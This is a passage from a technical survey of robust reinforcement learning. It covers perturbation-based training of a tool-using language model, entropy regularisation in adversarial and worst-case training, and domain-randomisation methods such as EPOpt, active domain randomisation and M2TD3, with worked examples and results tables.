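Across 21 models, observation perturbations reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while reward perturbations reduced it by about 40 and transition perturbations by about 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 38 points under transition perturbations, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 29.

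The researchers took an existing reinforcement learning recipe for a model with 3 billion parameters and changed only the training data. They replaced about 4,000 clean examples with examples containing 16 types of perturbation, drawn uniformly from the first three categories. They deliberately left out transition perturbations. Each gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on clean tasks and accuracy under that category of perturbation.

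| Training data | Clean accuracy | Observation gap | Action gap | Reward gap | Transition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tool training | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 65.8% | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| All perturbed | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Compared with clean training, fully perturbed training reduced the reward gap by 11.9 points, or about 26%, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. It also reduced the transition gap by 8.4 points, or about 27%, although the model had never trained on such errors. The action gap hardly changed, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity.

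They attribute the transfer to greater persistence. After clean training, the model failed 808 of the transition tests, and in 380 of those failures it gave up without calling a tool again. After perturbed training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240 of them. It made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, which suggests that it tried again more often but did not always choose correctly.

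The transfer looks smaller when compared with the original model, whose accuracy under transition perturbations was 37.1%. Clean training lowered this to 32.3%, whereas perturbed training raised it to 41.2%. Roughly half of perturbed training's advantage over clean training therefore comes from avoiding the loss that clean training caused. The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of test tasks, not variation between training runs, so another run could give a somewhat different result.

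A further experiment tested transfer between categories more directly. Training only on observation and action perturbations raised accuracy under reward perturbations from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included reward perturbations raised it to 30.3%. Observation and action perturbations alone thus produced a little over a third of the gain, and the rest required training on reward perturbations.

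## Entropy regularisation combined with an adversary or a worst-case model

In a method that also uses an adversary or a worst-case model, an entropy term can make the finished policy more robust, as in maximum-entropy training, or make the training problem easier to solve. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these effects, noting that earlier research linked policy entropy to more stable optimisation and better exploration as well as to robustness. A policy that owes its robustness to randomness must stay random after training, but entropy that only helps with training can fade before training ends and can belong to the adversary instead of the policy.

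### The robust entropy-regularised Bellman operator

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did not train an adversary. They gave the learning algorithm a short list of alternative simulators, such as three pole lengths for a cart that has to balance a pole. Their method changes the Bellman operator, the rule for updating the estimated value $V(s)$ of a state from the immediate reward and the value of the next state. For a policy $\pi$, the new rule is

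$$\mathcal{T}V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]\right].$$

- The first term is the immediate reward.
- The second term penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy $\bar\pi$. Averaged over actions, it equals the coefficient $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
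- The third term is the discounted value of the next state under the least favourable model in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$.

With a uniform reference policy, the penalty would have the same effect as the usual entropy bonus. Mankowitz and colleagues instead use the policy from the previous iteration, so their term penalises rapid change rather than low entropy. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, switching completely to one of them in a single iteration incurs a penalty of $0.69\alpha$. If the probability of that action instead rises by ten percentage points per iteration, the penalty is never more than $0.11\alpha$ in each iteration, and it disappears once the policy stops changing. The policy can therefore end up nearly deterministic, without the lasting randomness that Eysenbach and Levine's guarantees require.

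The operator also assumes rectangularity, so its values are more pessimistic than a pole of fixed length requires.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value estimates closer together. If $U$ and $V$ differ by at most 10 in every state, their expected values under the model that is worst for $V$ also differ by at most 10. The worst case for $U$ cannot be higher than its expected value under this model, so it exceeds the worst case for $V$ by at most 10. Swapping $U$ and $V$ gives the same limit in the other direction. The reward and the penalty are the same for both and cancel out, and discounting reduces the difference to at most $10\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the difference is at most 9 after one update and about 0.05 after fifty, so repeated updates lead to the same value function from any starting point.

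This guarantee is weak for neural networks, which can only approximate each update. The paper's bound on the final policy's loss multiplies the largest approximation error by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 19,800 for the discount factor of 0.99 in the experiments. An error of 0.01 therefore allows a loss of up to 198, more than the discounted value of 100 from receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. The proof also assumes a fixed reference policy, but the algorithm replaces it at every iteration.

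### One update, step by step

The base algorithm is MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), which alternates between training a critic and improving the policy. The robust version changes only the critic's training. Suppose that the agent takes an action with the nominal pole and receives a reward of 1. With invented values, the update goes as follows:

1. Starting from the same state and action, compute the next state for each of the three pole lengths.
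2. Estimate the value of each next state with the critic, say 60, 55 and 40, and subtract the penalties there, say 1, 2 and 1. This leaves 59, 53 and 39.
3. Take the lowest value and calculate the target, $1+0.99\times39=39.6$.
4. Move the critic's estimate for the original state and action towards 39.6.
5. Sample several actions in each state, give those with higher estimates exponentially larger weights, and train the policy to imitate the weighted actions.

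With only the nominal pole instead of the worst case, the target would be $1+0.99\times59=59.4$. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a milder "soft-robust" version, which averages the three values and would give a target of 50.8.

The agent collects all its experience in the nominal environment, and the other poles are used only in these one-step calculations. The method therefore needs either a simulator that can start from any recorded state with a different pole or a learned model that can predict the result.

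### Worst-case training with and without the penalty

The researchers tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. In each task they changed one physical parameter, with three values in the uncertainty set and three unseen values for testing. They trained each policy for 30,000 episodes and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives three examples.

| Task | Parameter | Values in training | Values in testing |
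|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balancing | Pole length | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 m | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 m |
| Cheetah, running | Torso length | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 m | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 m |
| Walker, walking | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 m | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 m |

Most test values lie outside the training range, so the tests mainly measure extrapolation. The researchers trained four main versions of the algorithm: plain MPO, E-MPO with the penalty, R-MPO with the worst case, and RE-MPO with both.

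| Comparison | What it tests | Result in unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| R-MPO with MPO | Worst case, without the penalty | The worst case helped |
| RE-MPO with E-MPO | Worst case, with the penalty | The worst case helped on all nine tasks |
| Versions with and without the penalty | Penalty | No worse on average, and considerably better on a few tasks, such as Cheetah |

Worst-case training clearly contributes more than the penalty here. Mankowitz and colleagues do not analyse whether the penalty helps more when training also includes the worst case, so the results do not show that the two techniques reinforce each other. Plain MPO already limits how far the policy can move in each update, so the experiment tests an additional penalty in the critic's values and has no baseline without regularisation.

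The soft-robust version did better than E-MPO on every task except Cheetah but did not outperform RE-MPO. In a wider test on two tasks, it did better than RE-MPO when the changes were small but lost this advantage as they grew. On Walker, RE-MPO learned to drag one leg, while the policy without worst-case training learned a regular gait.

The researchers also gave the SVG (stochastic value gradients) algorithm an ordinary policy-entropy bonus and added worst-case training to it. Worst-case training again improved robustness on both tasks tested, so the benefit does not depend on MPO's unusual penalty. They did not test SVG without the entropy bonus.

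A later version of the paper adds a much larger problem, in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a cube to a given orientation. The state has 79 dimensions and the action has 20. The uncertainty set contained three cube sizes. Mankowitz and colleagues found that RE-MPO did better than E-MPO, especially with smaller cubes, and could handle cubes well below the nominal size.

### Is the worst case really responsible?

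RE-MPO uses three next states for every action, so its advantage might come from more data. The researchers checked this by training E-MPO for three times as many episodes. The extra training did not improve E-MPO's robustness and sometimes made it worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment.

They then tried domain randomisation on cartpole balancing and pendulum swing-up, with the same three settings as in the uncertainty set. RE-MPO did significantly better on both. Using only three settings made domain randomisation a weak baseline, because it usually draws from a continuous range. The later version also tests domain randomisation with 100 settings, but only on the pendulum. It improved but still did not outperform RE-MPO with three. The comparison tests how well each method uses a few known settings, and two simple tasks cannot establish that worst-case training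 is better in general.

The soft-robust version also beat domain randomisation with three settings, although both use averages. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to the critic's updates, because domain randomisation averages the errors from several environments, while the soft-robust version averages the targets before computing the error. For the same state and action, however, both calculations give the critic the same update. The gap in performance must therefore come from the data. Domain randomisation collects whole episodes in each environment and gets one next state per action, while the soft-robust agent stays in the nominal environment and gets a next state from each of the three settings.

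Part of RE-MPO's advantage also depends on the choice of nominal environment. In the main experiments, the nominal value was always the smallest in the uncertainty set and often far from the test values. When the researchers moved it to the middle or top of the range on cartpole balancing, the versions with and without worst-case training performed about equally. On the pendulum, the middle value was still far from the test values, and RE-MPO kept a significant advantage.

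Robustness also depends on the choice of uncertainty set. On the pendulum, robustness improved as the researchers moved the set's largest value closer to the test values. On cartpole, where the test poles were 2.0 to 2.3 m long, raising the longest training pole to 3.5 m reduced RE-MPO's performance, though it remained well above E-MPO's. Designers must therefore still guess roughly which changes will occur, even when they use the worst case and the penalty.

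Recorded data can replace some of this guesswork. In an experiment without an entropy penalty, Mankowitz and colleagues trained models of the dynamics on 100 to one million recorded transitions and used them as the uncertainty set for R-MPO. Models trained on little data were too inaccurate to be useful. With an intermediate amount of data, R-MPO did better with the learned models than with exact simulators, especially under large changes. With more data, the difference disappeared. They suspect that slightly inaccurate models produce a small region of plausible but unfavourable next states around the true one.

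*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) replaces the short list with a continuous set, which contains every distribution of next states within a chosen distance of an estimated one. Its entropy term also compares the policy with a fixed reference distribution $\mu$, not with the previous policy. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\int\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\mu(da),$$

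where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. This formula is a smooth version of the maximum. If every $Q(s,a)$ changes by at most $c$, so does $V(s)$, which means that the robust operator remains a contraction and its repeated updates converge.

With a uniform reference, $\alpha=1$ and two actions worth 2 and 1, the formula gives 1.62, which is also the worst-case reward in the two-armed bandit with the corrected reward set. The operator can therefore be seen as protecting against two adversaries, one that changes the dynamics and an implicit one that changes the rewards. Here entropy contributes to robustness, at least in theory, because the reference stays fixed and the policy keeps some randomness.

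### Adding noise to the players' networks

When the uncertainty set is a list of three models, the algorithm can find the worst case by comparing three numbers. A learned adversary turns training into a game, and ordinary gradient updates can get stuck before reaching a solution. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, illustrate this with a policy that has one parameter, $\theta$, and an adversary that has one parameter, $\omega$, both between −2 and 2. The policy tries to raise the score

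$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega,$$

and the adversary tries to lower it. At the equilibrium, $\theta=\omega=0$, neither player can gain by changing its own parameter. But both gradients are also zero wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$, for instance at $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$. The policy's score there is −0.25, the lowest it can get against this adversary. Moving to $\theta=-2$ would raise the score to 2, but the gradient gives no indication of this.

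Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient updates with very small steps end up at such a point whenever $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5. Even an exact Newton method, which also uses second derivatives, does not reach the equilibrium from there. Their solution is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J+\epsilon\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,\qquad \omega\leftarrow\omega-\eta\nabla_\omega J+\epsilon\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi'.$$

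Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ is the noise level, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Starting from $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the average of $\theta\omega$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.489 after two updates. The proof shows that the players tend to leave the trap, but not that they reach the equilibrium.

In theory, the method looks for mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over complete sets of network weights:

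$$\max_p\ \min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\,[J(\theta,\omega)].$$

An adversary that samples its weights before each episode can produce the persistent but unpredictable wind that Vinitsky and colleagues described. The algorithm only approximates a mixed strategy. It averages the weights over noisy updates, carries one policy and one adversary forward, and reduces the noise during training. The finished policy is deterministic. Kamalaruban and colleagues say their examples are meant to show more stable training, not a better kind of equilibrium.

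The researchers tested the Langevin method on eight simulated robot tasks with the NR-MDP, in which the adversary's command has a weight of 10%. They used DDPG as the base algorithm and trained each policy for 500,000 steps with five seeds. The baselines solved the same game with ordinary gradients or with Extra-Adam, an optimiser that looks one step ahead before each update. The Langevin method did better overall than these baselines when the mass or friction changed after training. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' earlier approach had failed.

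The tuning favoured the new method. For each task, the researchers chose the new method's best noise settings from 24 combinations, while the baselines had six options. The Langevin method also took up to 15 gradient steps per update, while the ordinary gradient method took one.

A further experiment gave the adversary's command a weight of zero and reduced the number of gradient steps to one. What remained was DDPG with noise in the policy's weight updates, at no additional computing cost. In theory, this corresponds to maximising

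$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}[J(\theta)]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution over network weights and $\lambda$ is its coefficient. The objective favours regions where many similar networks perform well, so small changes to the weights do little harm. The resulting policies were about as robust as those trained against an adversary with ordinary gradients, or more so. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the noise itself and not from a better solution to the game.

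The researchers also built a version based on TD3 and compared it with ordinary SAC, which uses entropy regularisation but no adversary. The Langevin version was more robust on every task except Walker. The two methods differ in base algorithm, use of an adversary and type of noise, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the result.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Entropy can also smooth the game if both players receive a bonus for random actions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) sets out the theory for zero-sum games with a single decision and a finite number of actions. With a positive entropy coefficient for both players, the game has exactly one solution, called the quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses actions by the same exponential rule as a single maximum-entropy agent, using its expected payoffs against the other player. As the coefficients approach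 zero, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes this smoothing as essential for stable learning when the players approximate their values. It makes each player respond gradually to changes in the other's strategy, whereas without it a tiny change can make a player switch completely from one action to another.

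An invented game shows how the adversary's entropy affects the policy. A robot has to lean north or south before a gust arrives, and the adversary chooses the gust's direction. Leaning into a north wind earns a reward of 3, leaning into a south wind earns 1, and leaning the wrong way earns 0. The policy's entropy coefficient is 0.1 throughout. The last column gives the policy's average reward against an adversary that knows its probabilities and always chooses the direction that is worse for the policy.

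| Adversary's entropy coefficient | Robot leans north | Wind from north | Average reward at equilibrium | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 100% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 43% | 1.28 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 52% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 23% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Close to 0 | 25% | 22% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With an infinite coefficient, the wind is completely random. Leaning north then earns 1.5 on average and leaning south earns 0.5, so the robot almost always leans north. This problem is easy because the wind doesn't respond to the robot, but the policy earns almost nothing if the wind always comes from the south. As the coefficient falls, the adversary exploits the robot's tendency to lean north more often, and the robot has to mix its actions. The adversary's entropy makes the game easier but the robot's policy less robust, which is a reason to remove it before training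 ends.

### Making the adversary more rational during training

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, turn this progression into a training method called quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL). It extends RARL's objective with an entropy term for each player:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ J(\pi,\nu)+\alpha_\pi\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\alpha_\nu\mathcal{H}(\nu).$$

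The adversary minimises the whole expression, so the minus sign rewards it for higher entropy too. QARL starts with a high coefficient $\alpha_\nu$ for the adversary and gradually lowers it. It adjusts the policy's coefficient $\alpha_\pi$ automatically, as SAC usually does.

For robots with continuous actions, the exact equilibrium is too hard to compute, so QARL trains both players with SAC. *EvoQRE* (2026) points out that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning finds one player's best response to a fixed opponent, while an equilibrium requires both players to respond optimally to each other. Reddi and colleagues prove that two maximum-entropy policies form a quantal response equilibrium if each is optimal against the other, but they do not prove that alternating SAC updates will find such a pair.

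QARL draws the adversary's coefficient from a distribution $p$ and moves this distribution towards a target $q$, which is concentrated near zero:

$$\min_p\ D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha_\nu\sim p}[J]\ge\xi,\quad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\epsilon.$$

The first condition keeps the policy's return above a threshold $\xi$, and the second limits how much the distribution can change at once. DORAEMON uses a similar rule to widen its simulator ranges. Each iteration of QARL has four steps:

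1. Draw several coefficients from $p$.
2. Run episodes with each of them and update the adversary.
3. Run new episodes with the same coefficients and update the policy.
4. Estimate the policy's return and adjust $p$.

If the return falls below the threshold, the adversary's coefficient stays the same or rises again. In the experiments, its average started at 0.05 and had a target of 0.001. The theory begins with a completely random adversary, but in practice the adversary could choose harmful forces to some extent from the start.

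### What QARL's experiments compare

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. They evaluated the finished policies against a newly trained adversary and, without an adversary, in environments with changed properties such as mass and friction. Their baselines included RARL, the Langevin method and two methods that gradually increase the adversary's strength. CAT (curriculum adversarial training) does this on a fixed schedule, and Force Curriculum uses QARL's automatic rule to raise the adversary's maximum force. The table gives each method's average change relative to SAC without an adversary.

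| Method | Performance | Robustness to changed environments |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin method | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL scores highest in both columns. The performance column is hard to interpret because Reddi and colleagues describe performance as the result against a new adversary, but also explain the baselines' losses as lower nominal performance. The robustness column is clearer, and QARL improves on it by more than twice as much as the next best method.

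Force Curriculum is the most informative baseline because it uses the same automatic rule as QARL and also makes the adversary more dangerous over time. Its failure suggests that QARL's advantage comes from more than starting with an easy opponent. QARL may do better because its initially random adversary can apply large forces from the beginning, exposing the policy to many disturbances, whereas a weak adversary hardly disturbs it. In Lee and Lee's double-pendulum experiment, random forces alone made policies considerably more robust. Reddi and colleagues did not include a policy trained with random forces throughout, which would have tested this explanation.

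RARL did particularly badly when a cart had to swing up a pole and received a reward only near success. The adversary could easily keep the cart from getting that close, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. The Langevin method had the same problem. In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL's policy failed, but QARL's policy learned to brace one leg against the ground and move with the others, and it still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum sometimes managed this too, but the other methods did not.

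An ablation on three tasks varied $\epsilon$, the limit on how fast the adversary's coefficient can change. The adversary was still too random at the end of training when $\epsilon$ was too low, and its behaviour changed too abruptly for the policy to adapt when $\epsilon$ was too high. A value of 0.5 worked across all environments. QARL still requires a maximum force and a return threshold for each task. For Acrobot, a robot with two linked arms, the researchers had to limit the adversary's force to 0.0005 because larger forces made the policy collapse.

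The comparison tests the schedule for the adversary's entropy, not the effect of entropy in general. The policies in RARL and the other baselines also use SAC, as do nearly all the adversaries. RARL's adversary already has an entropy bonus, with a coefficient that SAC adjusts automatically. No experiment removes the policy's entropy term, so the results do not show how much of QARL's robustness comes from the policy's randomness.

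QARL is also harder to compare with the Langevin method and CAT, whose adversaries interfere with the robot's own motor commands. In QARL, RARL and Force Curriculum, the adversary instead applies outside forces at hand-picked points, such as the walking robot's feet. RARL is therefore the fairer comparison, and QARL's robustness score is nearly 39 percentage points higher than RARL's.

SAC remains a common starting point for adversarial training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) follows earlier work in using it, and credits its entropy term with persistent exploration and greater robustness. Separating those two effects would require training the same players with and without each entropy term, then testing the policies both when they sample actions and when they always take the most likely one.

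## Combining randomised simulators with worst-case selection

Domain randomisation usually draws simulators evenly from its parameter ranges, so a policy can earn a high average return and still fail in the few hard settings. Several methods keep the varied simulators but concentrate training on those where the policy does badly. This usually raises the return in hard settings and lowers the average a little, although a search for the worst simulator can also fail and lower both.

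### Training on the worst fraction of simulators

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues developed for the simulated hopper and HalfCheetah, maximises CVaR over simulators:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\ \big|\ J(\pi,P_\xi)\le y_\epsilon\big].$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the simulator's parameters, $p$ is their distribution, and $y_\epsilon$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction $\epsilon$ of simulators. With $\epsilon=1$ the method is ordinary domain randomisation. Each iteration has four steps:

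1. Draw 240 simulators from $p$.
2. Run the policy for one episode in each.
3. Keep the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes for $\epsilon=0.1$.
4. Update the policy with TRPO on those episodes only.

Suppose ten simulators give returns of 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 74, 60, 30 and 10, which average 70.4. With $\epsilon=0.2$, EPOpt keeps only the two episodes with the lowest returns, which average 20. Now suppose a more careful gait raised the 30 to 50 and the 10 to 40, but lowered the return by 8 in each of the other eight simulators. Plain averaging would favour the old gait, because the overall average would fall to 69.0, but EPOpt would favour the careful one, because the average of the two lowest returns would rise to 45.

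EPOpt only approximates its objective. The objective ranks simulators by their expected return, but the algorithm runs one episode in each, so an unlucky fall in an easy simulator can also put that episode in the worst group.

Using a small $\epsilon$ from the start makes learning unstable. TRPO makes successful episodes more likely and poor ones less likely, and a batch of failures contains little good behaviour to reinforce. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained with $\epsilon=1$ for the first 100 iterations and switched to the smaller value for the last 100.

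They varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested the policies on a grid of values for these parameters. The table compares policies trained with different values of $\epsilon$ to policies trained in a single simulator.

| Episodes used for updates | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no randomisation | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
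| All (plain averaging) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomisation alone accounts for the whole gain in the mean. Training on the worst 10% then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rises by only about a third, so the policy still fails in some settings. The benefit doesn't grow steadily as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Training on the worst half gave a lower 10th percentile than plain averaging, and training on the worst 5% lowered the mean further without improving on the results of training on the worst 10%.

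In a separate test that varied only the torso mass, the EPOpt policy did about as well at each mass as a policy trained for that mass, so it lost almost no performance in the nominal environment. EPOpt needs no extra simulation, but with $\epsilon=0.1$ it learns from only a tenth of the episodes it runs.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested whether the policy could handle changes in a parameter that stayed fixed during training. They set the torso mass to 6 and randomised the other three parameters. The policy still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass was also randomised in training.

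If the real robot's parameters lie far outside the initial distribution, EPOpt can adjust the distribution with data from that robot. It runs the current policy on the robot, gives more weight to the simulator parameters that make the observed motion likely, and trains the policy again. In a test with a simulated target, the hopper moved forward without falling after 5 episodes of data from the target. TRPO starting from random weights would have needed more than 20,000 episodes in the target to do as well as EPOpt did with 11.

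### Looking for settings that change the policy's behaviour

EPOpt still draws its simulators from a fixed distribution and throws most episodes away. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead train a sampler to propose useful simulators. (The similarly named automatic domain randomisation is a different method.)

Their first experiment used LunarLander, a game in which a small spacecraft has to land softly. They varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, where 13 is normal and weaker engines make landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on strengths sampled evenly from 8 to 20. Most of the second agent's training episodes had been easy.

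Designers rarely know in advance which settings are hard, so the method looks for them with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two kinds of episode apart:

1. The sampler proposes several simulator settings.
2. The agent runs one episode in each proposed simulator and one in a fixed reference simulator.
3. The discriminator estimates the probability that an episode came from a randomised simulator, and the sampler receives the logarithm of this probability as its reward.
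4. The agent trains on the randomised episodes only, with the usual task reward.

The sampler's reward is −0.11 if the discriminator is 90% sure that an episode came from a randomised simulator, and −0.69 if the discriminator can only guess. As the agent learns to behave normally in a difficult setting, the reward there falls and the sampler tries other settings. The sampler consists of several search policies, and an entropy term keeps them from all proposing the same setting.

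This procedure does not strictly select the worst case, because the sampler is not given the agent's return. A stronger engine may make the spacecraft descend differently and still land well, which earns the sampler a high reward. If the agent crashes in the same way in the reference simulator and in a randomised one, the discriminator can't distinguish the two, and the sampler earns little reward for choosing that randomised simulator again. Difference from the reference is a good proxy for difficulty only if the agent already performs well in the reference.

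On LunarLander, the sampler chose engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and moved to weak ones once the agent had mastered the strong ones. The resulting agent did nearly as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range of strengths from 8 to 11, while agents trained with even sampling failed with weak engines.

Mehta and colleagues also tested extrapolation by training a robot arm to push a puck to a target, then testing it in settings more slippery than any in the training range. The puck kept sliding after contact in only a quarter of the training settings. Active domain randomisation did better than even sampling in all but one test region and varied less between runs. On a second arm, with eight randomised motor parameters, it was again better and more consistent in a held-out setting with very weak motors.

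The gain over plain randomisation therefore appears mainly in the hard settings. The method needs twice as many episodes, because it pairs each randomised episode with one in the reference simulator, and the agent trains only on the randomised one. It also requires training the discriminator and the sampler.

### Searching for the worst simulator parameters

M2TD3 does aim for the worst case. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, extend TD3 with a critic $Q(s,a,\xi)$ that estimates the return of an action in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The training problem is

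$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat\xi\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q(s,\pi(s),\hat\xi)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains all allowed parameter values. The critic is differentiable, so the algorithm can find worse parameters by following its gradient instead of running the simulator at many settings. Only the critic receives $\xi$. The policy sees the state alone and can therefore run on a robot whose parameters nobody has measured.

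The algorithm keeps five candidates for the worst setting. At each policy update, it does the following:

1. Use the critic to find the candidate with the lowest estimated return.
2. Change the policy to raise the return under that candidate.
3. Move the same candidate in the direction that lowers the return.
4. Replace a candidate with a random one if it is very close to another or is the worst in fewer than about 5% of updates.

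Several candidates are necessary because the worst setting can jump between distant values. On HalfCheetah, the worst friction switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. An algorithm with a single candidate near 0.1 could make the policy robust there without detecting that the policy's performance had become worse at 4.0.

For the first 100,000 steps, M2TD3 uses ordinary domain randomisation, drawing parameters evenly from the whole range so that the critic learns about all of it. After that, it draws them from around the five candidates, with a spread that shrinks to a tenth of its initial size by the middle of training. The parameters stay fixed within each episode, which avoids the extra pessimism that rectangularity adds.

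Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained each policy ten times and tested it on a grid of 10 to 1,000 parameter settings, with 30 episodes in each. The "worst case" is the lowest average return on this grid. Domain randomisation also used TD3, so the comparison is less confounded than most. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task and varied parameters | Worst case, randomisation | Worst case, M2TD3 | Average, randomisation | Average, M2TD3 |
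|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso and leg mass | 1,640 | 4,130 | 6,320 | 5,440 |
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass | 318 | 822 | 932 | 966 |
| Walker, friction and torso mass | 2,310 | 3,140 | 4,540 | 4,720 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | 3,190 | 3,140 | 5,930 | 3,890 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 6,760 | 5,270 | 8,110 | 6,000 |

M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had a better average on 13. On Ant, M2TD3's average was 14% lower, but its worst case was two and a half times as high. On the pendulum and Walker, M2TD3 did better on both measures.

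HalfCheetah shows the opposite outcome. Narrowing the friction range from 0.1–4 to 0.1–3 more than doubled domain randomisation's worst-case return, and it then did much better than M2TD3 on both worst-case and average return. In theory, a method that maximises the worst case should never do worse on it than one that maximises the average. Tanabe and colleagues explain that if returns vary little across the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, and averages are easier to optimise. Worst-case search is more useful when a few settings are much harder than the rest.

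They also tried a softer version, which trains against all five candidates and weights each by how often it has been the worst. It had a better worst case than the original on 9 of the 19 tasks, so neither version is clearly better.

An ablation on the inverted pendulum varied the number of candidates. The worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. It was 541 when rarely selected candidates were not replaced. These results suggest that using several candidates helps, but the standard errors are around 100 points or more, and the difference between one and five candidates is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

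The base algorithm mattered more. When Tanabe and colleagues replaced TD3 with the older DDPG, the worst-case return on the Walker task in the table fell from 3,140 to 850, far below the return from domain randomisation with TD3. Comparing a worst-case method on one base algorithm with domain randomisation on another can therefore easily give the wrong answer.

### Mixing the average and the worst case without named parameters

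All these methods need a list of simulator parameters to vary. Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*, avoid the list by perturbing the robot's state. They reason that a heavier torso or a slippery floor slightly changes the state the robot reaches after each action. An adversary can imitate many such changes by moving the robot to a nearby state with a low value. This changes the robot's actual state, unlike an attack on observations.

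An adversary that did this at every step would make the policy too cautious. The relaxed version mixes the normal transition with the adversarial one in adjustable proportions. If the normal next state is worth 10 and the worst nearby state is worth 4, a weight of 25% on the adversary gives an expected value of 8.5. The objective therefore accounts for both the average and the worst case. The designer has to decide how far the adversary may move the state, instead of choosing ranges for mass and friction. Some of the states within that distance may not correspond to any physical change.

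### Regret and impossible environments

A worst-case search settles on an impossible environment, such as a floor with no friction, whenever its range includes one. Dennis and colleagues (2020), who introduced a method called PAIRED, replace low return with high regret as the criterion for choosing environments. Regret is the return that the policy misses compared with the best possible policy for the same environment:

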